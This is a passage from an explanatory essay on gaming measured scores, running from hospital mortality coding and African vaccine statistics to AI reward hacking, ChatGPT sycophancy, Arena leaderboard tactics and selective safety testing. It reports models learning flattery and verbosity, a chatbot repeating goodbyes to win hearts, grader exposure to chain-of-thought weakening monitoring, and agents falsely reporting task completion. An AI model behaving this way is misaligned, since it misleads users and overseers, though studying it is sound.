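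Jarman suspected that the rise in palliative coding was deliberate. In evidence to a public inquiry, reported by the trade magazine HSJ in 2011, he described a "concerted effort" by Mid Staffordshire and two nearby trusts. Within months in 2008, palliative coding had climbed to about 30% at Mid Staffordshire, almost 40% at George Eliot and 78% at Walsall (apparently of deaths, not of all patients). He said this was possible only if they had become "terminal care hospitals overnight". Walsall replied that its coders had misread an internal instruction. The inquiry found no dishonest manipulation or coordinated plan, but concluded that gaming was possible and that good results needed independent checks.

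High use of the code can also be proper. Another trust, which ran the Lister Hospital, faced the same suspicion and pointed out that it had managed a hospice since 2006, according to The Comet's *Lister Hospital Trust refutes claims of trying to ‘hide poor care’*. Jarman, replying to Hawkes, said that palliative coding made little difference to how the great majority of hospitals compared, and that statisticians could detect sudden changes in coding. There is also some evidence against widespread manipulation. Imperial College sends trusts an alert when deaths from a particular condition look too high. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system with subsequent hospital mortality in England* reports that most trusts changed some of their data after alerts about heart attacks or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But the changes raised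 the relative risk of death by 1% to 5%, so they did not make the trusts look better.

Doubts about coding also did harm. Mid Staffordshire's ratio was high before it improved, and inspectors who later visited the hospital found poor care. Before they came, the regional health authority had put most of its effort into challenging the statistics and had hardly examined how the hospital was treating patients. Because everybody knew that coding could distort the ratio, managers had a respectable reason to dismiss a correct warning.

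Statisticians have since had to decide whether to keep the palliative code in their calculations. NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2025) explains that England's official indicator leaves it out because trusts record palliative care so differently, and that each trust's palliative share is published alongside. Telstra Health UK, Dr Foster's successor, initially recommended keeping the code. Its *Palliative Care in the HSMR Discussion* (2022) shows that the share of patients with the code ranged from 0.9% to 5.7% between trusts, and that trusts with their own palliative team found it easier to use. Among patients with blood poisoning, those with the code were four times as likely to die, and dropping it made the predictions worse for every group of diagnoses. Counting the code penalises trusts without a palliative team, but ignoring it makes trusts that care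 for many dying people look dangerous.

Telstra Health UK later changed its mind, after an outside review it had commissioned found that the palliative care code could bias the results. Among other changes, the revised ratio leaves out that code, adds a measure of frailty, covers a different set of illnesses and excludes stillbirths. The company says in an article it sponsored that the changes together moved nearly a third of trusts into a different performance band for 2022–23. The care those trusts gave that year was the same under both versions, so their band depended on the choice of method.

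### Errors that a user can correct

Whether a user can correct the distortion depends largely on whether coding changed everywhere or only in some places. Suppose the invented hospital has a neighbour with equally sick patients and also 60 deaths. In both, 400 of the 1,000 patients have heart failure, and each hospital records either all of these cases or a random half. If statisticians recalculate the risks each year from the two hospitals' combined records, the ratios are as follows.

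| Hospitals that record all 400 cases | First hospital | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first | 93 | 108 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

The recalculation removes the whole effect when both hospitals code more fully. If only one does, it appears better than its neighbour, although neither has any false codes. The neighbour's ratio gets worse even though the neighbour has changed nothing. Frankel and Kartik describe the same problem for homes with unequal gaming ability.

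Researchers can adjust for general shifts. Ody and colleagues knew when and how the claim form had changed, so they could ignore every code after the ninth. *Trends in Mortality After Incident Hospitalization for Heart Failure Among Medicare Beneficiaries* checked its results by letting the risk attached to each condition vary from year to year. If a diagnosis becomes more common because doctors now record milder cases, the estimated risk attached to it falls. But like Medicare's uniform cut to risk scores, this adjustment corrects only the average.

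Correction is even harder when codes determine which patients are included in the comparison, as they did with broken hips in Mid Staffordshire. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance caused by inaccurate coding in administrative health data* compares hospital codes with a review of patients' charts. When the researchers identified sepsis patients from the charts and took only their other illnesses from the codes, hospitals' adjusted death rates were close to the correct ones, with a correlation of 0.91. When they also used the codes to identify the sepsis patients, the correlation fell to 0.09, so ranking hospitals by those rates would have been little better than ranking them at random. Adjusting for age or illness cannot add back patients whom a hospital failed to code. These errors may have had nothing to do with money, but an incentive to use a code more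 freely could produce the same kind of error.

### Vaccinations and school enrolment in Africa

Outside hospitals, users can sometimes check an official count against data from people who gain nothing from the count. In *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2015) compared government figures from several African countries with household surveys, in which interviewers question families directly, and found that the official figures tended to exaggerate progress.

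Inflated figures misled donors in one of the two main cases and governments in the other. In the first, an aid programme rewarded governments for the vaccination rates they reported themselves. The researchers estimate that this led to a 5% overstatement, across 41 African countries, of the number of children who had received the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, according to the Center for Global Development, where both worked. In the second, primary schools had depended on fees from parents, so they gained no fees by inventing pupils. When governments replaced the fees with a grant for each pupil, official enrolment diverged from survey findings.

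A 5% overstatement of vaccine coverage can lead to a much larger error for someone looking for the children who were missed. If 80% of a country's children have had the vaccine and the government reports 84%, a health planner will think that 16 in every 100 still need it. The true number is 20, so the plan will leave out a fifth of the unvaccinated children.

Household surveys can correct a national total like this one, but they are less useful for running a health service. In another post for the Center for Global Development, Sandefur describes a choice between good surveys of limited relevance and poor administrative data that fit what governments need. A survey may show that a country has overstated its vaccinations by 5%, but it usually reaches too few families in each district to show where the unvaccinated children live. The ministry still has to use the clinics' own counts to decide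 where to send the vaccine.

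## AI training signals that are also used to judge the model

A household survey can check a ministry's vaccine count because each child has either had the third dose or not. AI developers often have no comparable check. When a chatbot advises somebody on a quarrel with her sister, for example, no record shows how good the advice was. Developers therefore have to build a measure of quality before they can train a model to score higher on it. They are then tempted to use the same measure, or a closely related one, to decide whether the training worked.

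### Where the reward comes from

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, which repeatedly scores the model's answers with a reward signal and adjusts the model to raise the score. There are usually several signals, each with its own weight, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.

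Some signals start with paid raters, who see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Since people can't rate millions of answers, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, and a standard formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer. A one-point gap gives a probability of 73%, and a two-point gap gives 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices, and it can then score answers that nobody has rated.

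Users also rate answers by clicking a thumbs-up or a heart. A third source of ratings is a model that grades each answer, often against a written checklist called a rubric. This allows training on open-ended tasks, such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness among the habits that models learn from such graders.

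### When the reward rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model is trained heavily to raise its score from a reward model. They needed to know the true quality of every answer, and human ratings would have cost too much. They instead used a "gold standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) and treated its scores as the truth. They used its judgements of pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, much as a developer would use human raters' choices.

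The simplest way to apply pressure is to have a language model write n answers and let the small reward model pick its favourite. As n grew, the small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how soon the decline begins. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of 150 answers gives a d of about 2 and a gain of 1.0. Picking the best of 22,000 gives a d of about 3 and a gain of only 0.75, so nearly 150 times as many candidates lead to a worse choice. The researchers fitted the formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise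 and fall, with a slightly different formula.

Random error explains part of the gap between the two scores. If the small model's score is true quality plus unrelated noise, part of its top choice's high score will be due to luck. On average, each extra point of score then brings only a fraction of a point of true quality. That fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality, the same ratio as in Frankel and Kartik's formula for care homes. If the share is 50%, two more points of score mean one more point of quality. Noise of this kind would slow the improvement but not reverse it.

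Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to relationships that hold for ordinary answers but fail for unusual ones. Longer ordinary answers may be better, so the reward model learns to favour length. Training then produces answers so long that further length makes them worse. This explanation is close to Goodhart's original remark about statistical regularities.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A larger language model started from a higher level but went wrong at about the same point. The experiment leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want, because the gold standard was a model. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for stronger models, and today's are far stronger.

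### Newer measurements

How far a developer can safely push depends on how much rating data it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold standard of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on d², the distance the model may move. When they increased M from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score followed the predicted curve closely. The returns are poor: ignoring constants, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by about 40%. The formula also suggests a stopping rule, which is to let K grow in step with log M. A tighter limit wastes some of the data, and a looser one risks over-optimisation. The researchers selected among answers written in advance and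 didn't train a model on the reward, so the rule still needs testing in ordinary training.

A flawed reward doesn't always make a model worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that equals true quality plus a constant, which does no harm because it still ranks all answers correctly. Errors do damage when they favour some answers over others and training exploits them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment with eight biases planted in model graders. Training began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

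Once a model learns to exploit an error in its reward, the quality of its answers can drop quickly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small experiment on legal questions in which the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. After all 476 steps, the model failed 141 of 320 held-out questions that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 went from wrong to right. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

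A better training grader reduces some of this distortion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used one model to grade answers in training and reserved a panel of three stronger models for evaluation. When the training grader was weak, its scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. *Checking the Checkers* found that under a weak grader of medical answers, the undeserved share of newly credited checklist items grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend under a strong grader, but judges who compared answers without the checklist still preferred the model from before the training on 78.4% of prompts.

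The gains came mostly on items that checked for the presence of something in the answer, and the checklist left out important ways an answer can be bad. A strong grader can apply such a checklist accurately and still reward a bad answer. Australian auditors had the same difficulty with physiotherapy for pain, because residents had received the treatment whether or not it suited them.

### Hearts at Meta

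Meta used the same user reaction to train its chatbot and to evaluate it. Users can put a heart on a response, and about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts. They used its predictions as a training reward and recommended them as a check before release, and they counted real hearts in live tests with users.

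The predictor seemed to work very well as a release check, because its average score across ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users actually gave. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly for hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

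| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the original data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a pleasant chat. The versions trained for hearts said "bye" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Per 100,000 responses, it received about 28 more hearts than the baseline and said "bye" in about 2,100 more responses.

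The predictor was still right that users would give more hearts. But hearts were an unreliable measure of satisfaction, and a live test that counts hearts can't detect that problem. Choosing by hearts alone would have led to the release of the version with the repeated goodbyes. Han and colleagues preferred the middle version because they also looked at helpfulness and read the conversations. They advise against using predicted hearts as the only release check.

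### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar overlap contributed to a much more public failure at OpenAI. In April 2025, while preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. These data are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to like responses that agree with them.

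An extra signal can change what training favours. In an invented example, a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 8 on the main reward and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the candid answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4. The change in weights reverses the result even though the answers are the same and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

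Before release, OpenAI tested candidate versions in several ways, including a live test on a small share of users. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. User approval therefore counted both in training and in the decision to release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that a version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

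OpenAI released the update anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided the update was a failure. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

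The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the *New York Times* that the tone team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company put the users' response ahead of the testers' doubts, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

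The live test had correctly shown that users liked HH, but it was a poor check because it measured much the same thing the model had already been trained to do well. The testers applied a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number suggests.

The use of thumbs ratings for both training and evaluation only partly explains the problem. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model sycophantic. The changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model also did well on fixed sets of test questions, because none of the tests used for release measured sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. A separate measure would have protected OpenAI only if it had measured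 sycophancy.

OpenAI concluded in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, it promised to change how it approves releases by adding tests for sycophancy, taking testers' spot checks more seriously, and letting behaviour problems block a release even when live tests looked good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification.

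According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late-March version that OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH was also sycophantic, but the company kept it because it didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. It remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't be attributed to the thumbs data, since HH was in general use for only a few days and other features of the chatbot may have mattered more.

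### Graders that saw written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought or CoT, before they answer, and developers read it as evidence when they monitor a model. This evidence is more trustworthy if graders never score the reasoning, because training then puts no direct pressure on it. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had accidentally shown it to some graders. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this affected 1.5% of training attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking and 8% of training episodes for three Anthropic models. OpenAI investigated its incident and concluded that substantial harm to monitoring was unlikely. The reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. But the tests could have missed a small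 effect, and part of OpenAI's argument relied on unpublished information.

### How far the comparison with upcoding holds

The two problems look much alike to the people who rely on the scores. An inflated acuity score misleads the roster manager about Mrs Ellis, and a satisfaction score raised by flattery misleads the team that decides whether to release the model. This can happen even when the residents had every condition recorded and the users really did click thumbs-up.

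Scores rise for different reasons in AI training than in a care home. Somebody at the care home can want the extra subsidy, but a model in training receives nothing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a program that earned its reward by collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the program learned to run right rather than look for the coin. It didn't need a plan to cheat, because the reward had reinforced running right. Fraud therefore has no clear counterpart here. More capable models may come to pursue the reward itself, which is what Højmark and colleagues set out to measure, but a reward can reinforce the wrong behavior long before that. Diagnosis coding in hospitals can also drift without anyone intending it, for instance when new software fills in more diagnoses.

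The home also has a reason to stop, because in Frankel and Kartik's model each further point costs it more than the last. A training algorithm keeps going as long as it can find a way to raise the reward, so developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the result for a given distance from the original model, though they warn that other settings might change this.

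Training also involves far more attempts. Meta's run had about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, or 1.3 million examples in all. An oddity that turns up in one answer in 10,000 would appear about 130 times, and if it happens to earn a higher reward, training can make it common. Nobody has to search for such oddities, whereas Australian care homes had to pay consultants to learn which entries brought in money.

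OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of this kind. The company had built a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it later audited, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that did not. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, almost 80 times as many per response as other answers. The habit also spread to answers without that personality, and probably grew stronger when OpenAI used model-written examples as later training data.

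Once OpenAI had found the cause, it removed the reward and filtered the data. A developer can change a reward for its next training run, whereas Medicare took three years to phase in its new risk model and had to contend with insurers' objections. But the developer has to notice the problem first. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblin references, so it produced them too, and the company had to add an instruction against them to its coding tool.

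A developer can also periodically collect fresh ratings and retrain the reward model, so that it learns about the strange answers that training has begun to produce. Gao and colleagues derive a formula in which splitting the same amount of training into k rounds improves the true result by an amount proportional to log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. Their derivation also implies that retraining does nothing about ordinary noise in the ratings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

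A developer normally wants to find these faults because a bad reward makes its own product worse, whereas a care home profits from inflating a form. The developer has less reason to look for them when the inflated number also helps sell the model.

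## AI test scores that bring the developer or the evaluator money

AI companies quote test scores when they launch a model, and a developer whose model tops a well-known ranking can expect more sales and easier fundraising. The developer therefore gains money from a high score, as the care home did in Mrs Ellis's case. The organisation that runs the test also has its own interests, since developers may pay it fees and give it early access to new models, and it could lose both by offending them. The public, including a hospital that wants software to draft its letters, needs to know what the model can do. In Mrs Ellis's case, the agency that received the score also paid the subsidy, so it had a reason to check for exaggeration, whereas an AI evaluator may earn its income from the companies it ranks.

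### How votes become a ranking

Arena runs the best-known public ranking of AI models. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the ranking in launch announcements, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and Arena then reveals the names. According to its *FAQ*, Arena counts only votes cast while the models were anonymous.

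Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models use to convert a gap between two scores into a probability. It chooses the scores whose predicted win rates best fit the votes. Two models that have never been matched against each other can still be compared through shared opponents. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

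The leading models have similar scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. That is a gap of about 56 points across 19 places, or roughly three points a place, so an error of ten points can move a model several places.

### Why it pays to enter several versions

Suppose ten developers each have a model with a true score of 1,300. Because the number of votes is limited, measured scores have a standard error of ten points. Nine developers enter their model once. The tenth privately enters five copies of its model, which score 1,292, 1,297, 1,301, 1,306 and 1,314, and publishes only the 1,314.

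The highest of five scores that vary by chance is on average about 12 points too high, and the highest of 20 is about 19 points too high. Suppose ten developers have equally good models, and nine enter one copy each while the tenth enters five. Each of the 14 entries is equally likely to have the highest score, so the tenth developer's chance of coming first is 5 in 14, or 36%, instead of the 10% it would be with a single entry. Hays and colleagues give this chance as k/(k + n − 1) for n developers, one of whom enters k copies.

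Real versions usually differ a little. If their true scores vary about as much as the measurement error, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average version is real and half is luck. New votes collected after the developer has chosen will remove the half due to luck and leave the real half, as they should, because the developer did find a version that voters prefer.

### What the Leaderboard Illusion study found

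*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena, and they began the study because they thought Arena was showing one of these models to users too rarely. They found that developers could test several versions privately and leave the scores unpublished. Between January and March 2025, just before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main ranking, and Google tested 10. Meta tested another 16 on the ranking for models that handle images. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

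They also entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the better of two scores is exploiting that noise. Hays and colleagues add that Arena's ranking did not allow ties when they wrote, so two models received different places even when the votes showed no clear difference between them.

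Arena had a better case on the size of the effect. In one passage, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation mixed real differences between versions with luck, and that the researchers had simply chosen how much the scores varied. In Arena's own simulation, which started from real voting data, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and this gain fell towards zero as new votes came in. Until those votes arrive, 11 points is still worth three or four places at the spacing Hays and colleagues observed.

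The two sides also disagreed about who could test privately. Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. A university team with only one model to enter would not benefit from being allowed to test many.

### Practice on the voters' own questions

Private tests also give developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the data on Arena and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Arena objected to the researchers' figure of under 9% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The researchers' figure covered only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones brings their total to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

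To find out how much such data might help, the researchers trained versions of a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena users' questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. Arena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model as judge, so the result isn't evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings. As with Meta's prediction of hearts, though, a correlation among existing models may not hold for a model trained to do well on the test. The experiment is good evidence that a developer could gain from the data, but it can't show how much any developer did gain on Arena.

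The clearest documented distortion occurred at the launch of Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta advertised a high Arena score for Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, but the version on Arena was not the one it had released for download. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that the Arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". That version had ranked second, but the downloadable one came about 32nd when Arena tested it.

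In a statement reported by The Decoder, Arena argued that if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people's preferences, that is a good thing. This is reasonable when people vote for the more useful answer. But users also liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site. Collecting more votes does not help with either problem, because the extra voters have the same tastes.

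### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena had adopted one of them in full by October 2026, judging by its rules in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted: the developer receives these results privately |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Not adopted: several are allowed, "subject to our system's constraints" |
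| Remove the same share of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted: Arena may retire models for reasons such as age or price |
| Show users the pairs whose order is least certain | Not adopted: public models usually have equal chances of selection, with adjustments |
| List all models removed from the voting | Adopted |

The list of removed models goes back to June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that Arena had almost stopped showing to users, only 47 of which it had officially listed as retired.

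Arena also made two useful changes of its own. If it collected votes on a model before release, it now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer that wants a score published on launch day must also confirm in writing that the model on Arena is the one it will release. If the two differ, as happened with Llama 4, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

New votes will eventually correct a lucky score. But the launch announcement comes out while the score is still preliminary, and customers who read it may never check the score again.

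### Ranking one's own models in advance

Developers would still have a reason to enter copies of their models even if every score were published. Hays and colleagues analyze a setting with no private testing, where the developer wants one of its models to come first. Each extra copy gives the developer another chance at first place. It also changes the competition slightly, because the other models now have to play against it, but Hays and colleagues prove that with enough votes and models this change is too small to cancel the benefit of the extra chance. The extra copy helps when the model has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning.

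They tested this with a simulation that treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. They added one to five copies of each model and drew new votes at random. With a single copy, some models rose seven places or more. The gains were largest in categories such as coding, where Arena had 30 votes or fewer for each pair of models. The simulation favoured Arena because the simulated voters behaved exactly as Arena's formula assumes.

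Their remedy, called You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models before the votes are counted. No model can then score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters identical copies A and B and ranks A first. If A scores 1,290 and B scores 1,312, B's score drops to 1,290. If the scores are reversed, both stand. The developer's best score is always A's, as if it had never entered B. Arena doesn't need to know which models are copies, which would be hard to find out when developers keep their models secret.

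If developers rank their models correctly, the adjustment cannot increase the largest error in the scores. But they may not know the right order, or may prefer to submit a wrong one. For example, a developer's closed model might be slightly better than its open-weight model but have no chance of topping the overall ranking, while the open-weight model could come first in its own category. Ranking the closed model higher could lower the open-weight model's score, so the developer has a reason to reverse the order. Hays and colleagues suggest that Arena could adjust scores separately within each category. Alternatively, it could apply the developer's order only where the margins of error overlap, so that the order cannot change clear results.

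If Arena used new votes for the public scores, private testing would even be useful under this scheme, because it would help a developer rank its models. Arena doesn't ask developers for such a ranking. Having one also wouldn't have prevented the trouble with Llama 4, because the method assumes that votes measure what users of the leaderboard want to know.

### How Arena earns its money

Arena had no paid product until September 2025, when it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that it said would give companies, AI developers and others detailed analysis based on its users' feedback. The Next Web reports that sales were running at $30 million a year by that December and $100 million a year by June 2026. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) lists the model developers OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers.

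The research firm Sacra explains that Arena's customers pay according to use, so revenue grows with the number of comparisons, votes and prompts they run. Sacra infers from the rapid growth that a few leading developers and large companies supplied most of the revenue at first. If private versions count towards that use, a cap of three at a time would cost Arena money. It would also annoy the customers who test the most.

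Investors put another $200 million into Arena in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Announcing the investment, Arena said that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use. It released a new ranking of how well models behave, which covers faults such as acting without permission and falsely reporting a task as complete. Several OpenAI models were near the top, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

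OpenAI is a customer of Arena, but its models' high places are not evidence of favouritism, since models that behave better would also rank high. Nobody has shown that Arena changed a score for a customer. Arena has published its ranking code and some of its data, which makes crude manipulation harder. It is harder for outsiders to check how Arena chooses which models to show, how many private tests to allow and which new rankings to build. Arena has a financial reason to please developers when it makes these choices, although it would also lose its business if the public stopped trusting the ranking.

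### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Owning the test can create a similar conflict. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

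In January 2025, critics objected that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, and had seen much of it before advertising its own model's score. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's involvement earlier, and conceded that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

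An OpenAI researcher said that the company had downloaded the FrontierMath problems only after settling its training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. If so, the benchmark met both conditions for a held-out test, but outsiders could not confirm the researcher's account.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and got about 10%. Epoch did not accuse OpenAI of cheating. The released model differed from the one announced in December, OpenAI had probably let its version compute for longer, and the two tests used different selections of problems. These differences could explain the gap even if OpenAI never trained on the answers. It remains only a possibility that the problems were used to inflate o3's score. The late disclosure of the arrangement between OpenAI and Epoch is well documented, and they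 could have avoided much of the suspicion by disclosing it at the start.

### Safety tests that can delay a launch

Developers also test their own models for dangerous abilities and for willingness to help with crimes. A high score may oblige the company to add safeguards or postpone a launch. If a month's delay would cost $200 million in sales, the company has a strong reason to prefer a low score. The company often also writes the test, sets the maximum acceptable score and decides whether the model has passed.

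Arena's first safety ranking of AI agents shows how much a score can depend on the method. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, gave each to 15 open-weight models five times in an offline environment, and had other models grade the results. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied at least once in five tries with 28.8% of requests, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). For the most compliant model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, the two figures were 44.2% and 68.3%.

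A company with a limit of 20% could report the average of 15% and launch, or report 28.8% and delay. Both figures are accurate, but the second is more relevant when a criminal can ask again. Testers can also define a refusal in different ways. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused after it had already used one of its tools, and a tester who reads only the final answer would count these as refusals.

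A company can also repeat a test until it gets the result it wants. If a model is exactly at the limit and has a 50% chance of passing each time, the chance of at least one pass in three attempts is 87.5%. The calculation is the same as for entering several copies in Arena, except that here the company wants the lowest score. It might have a good reason for each repeat, such as a fault in the grading software, but it may look for faults only after a failure.

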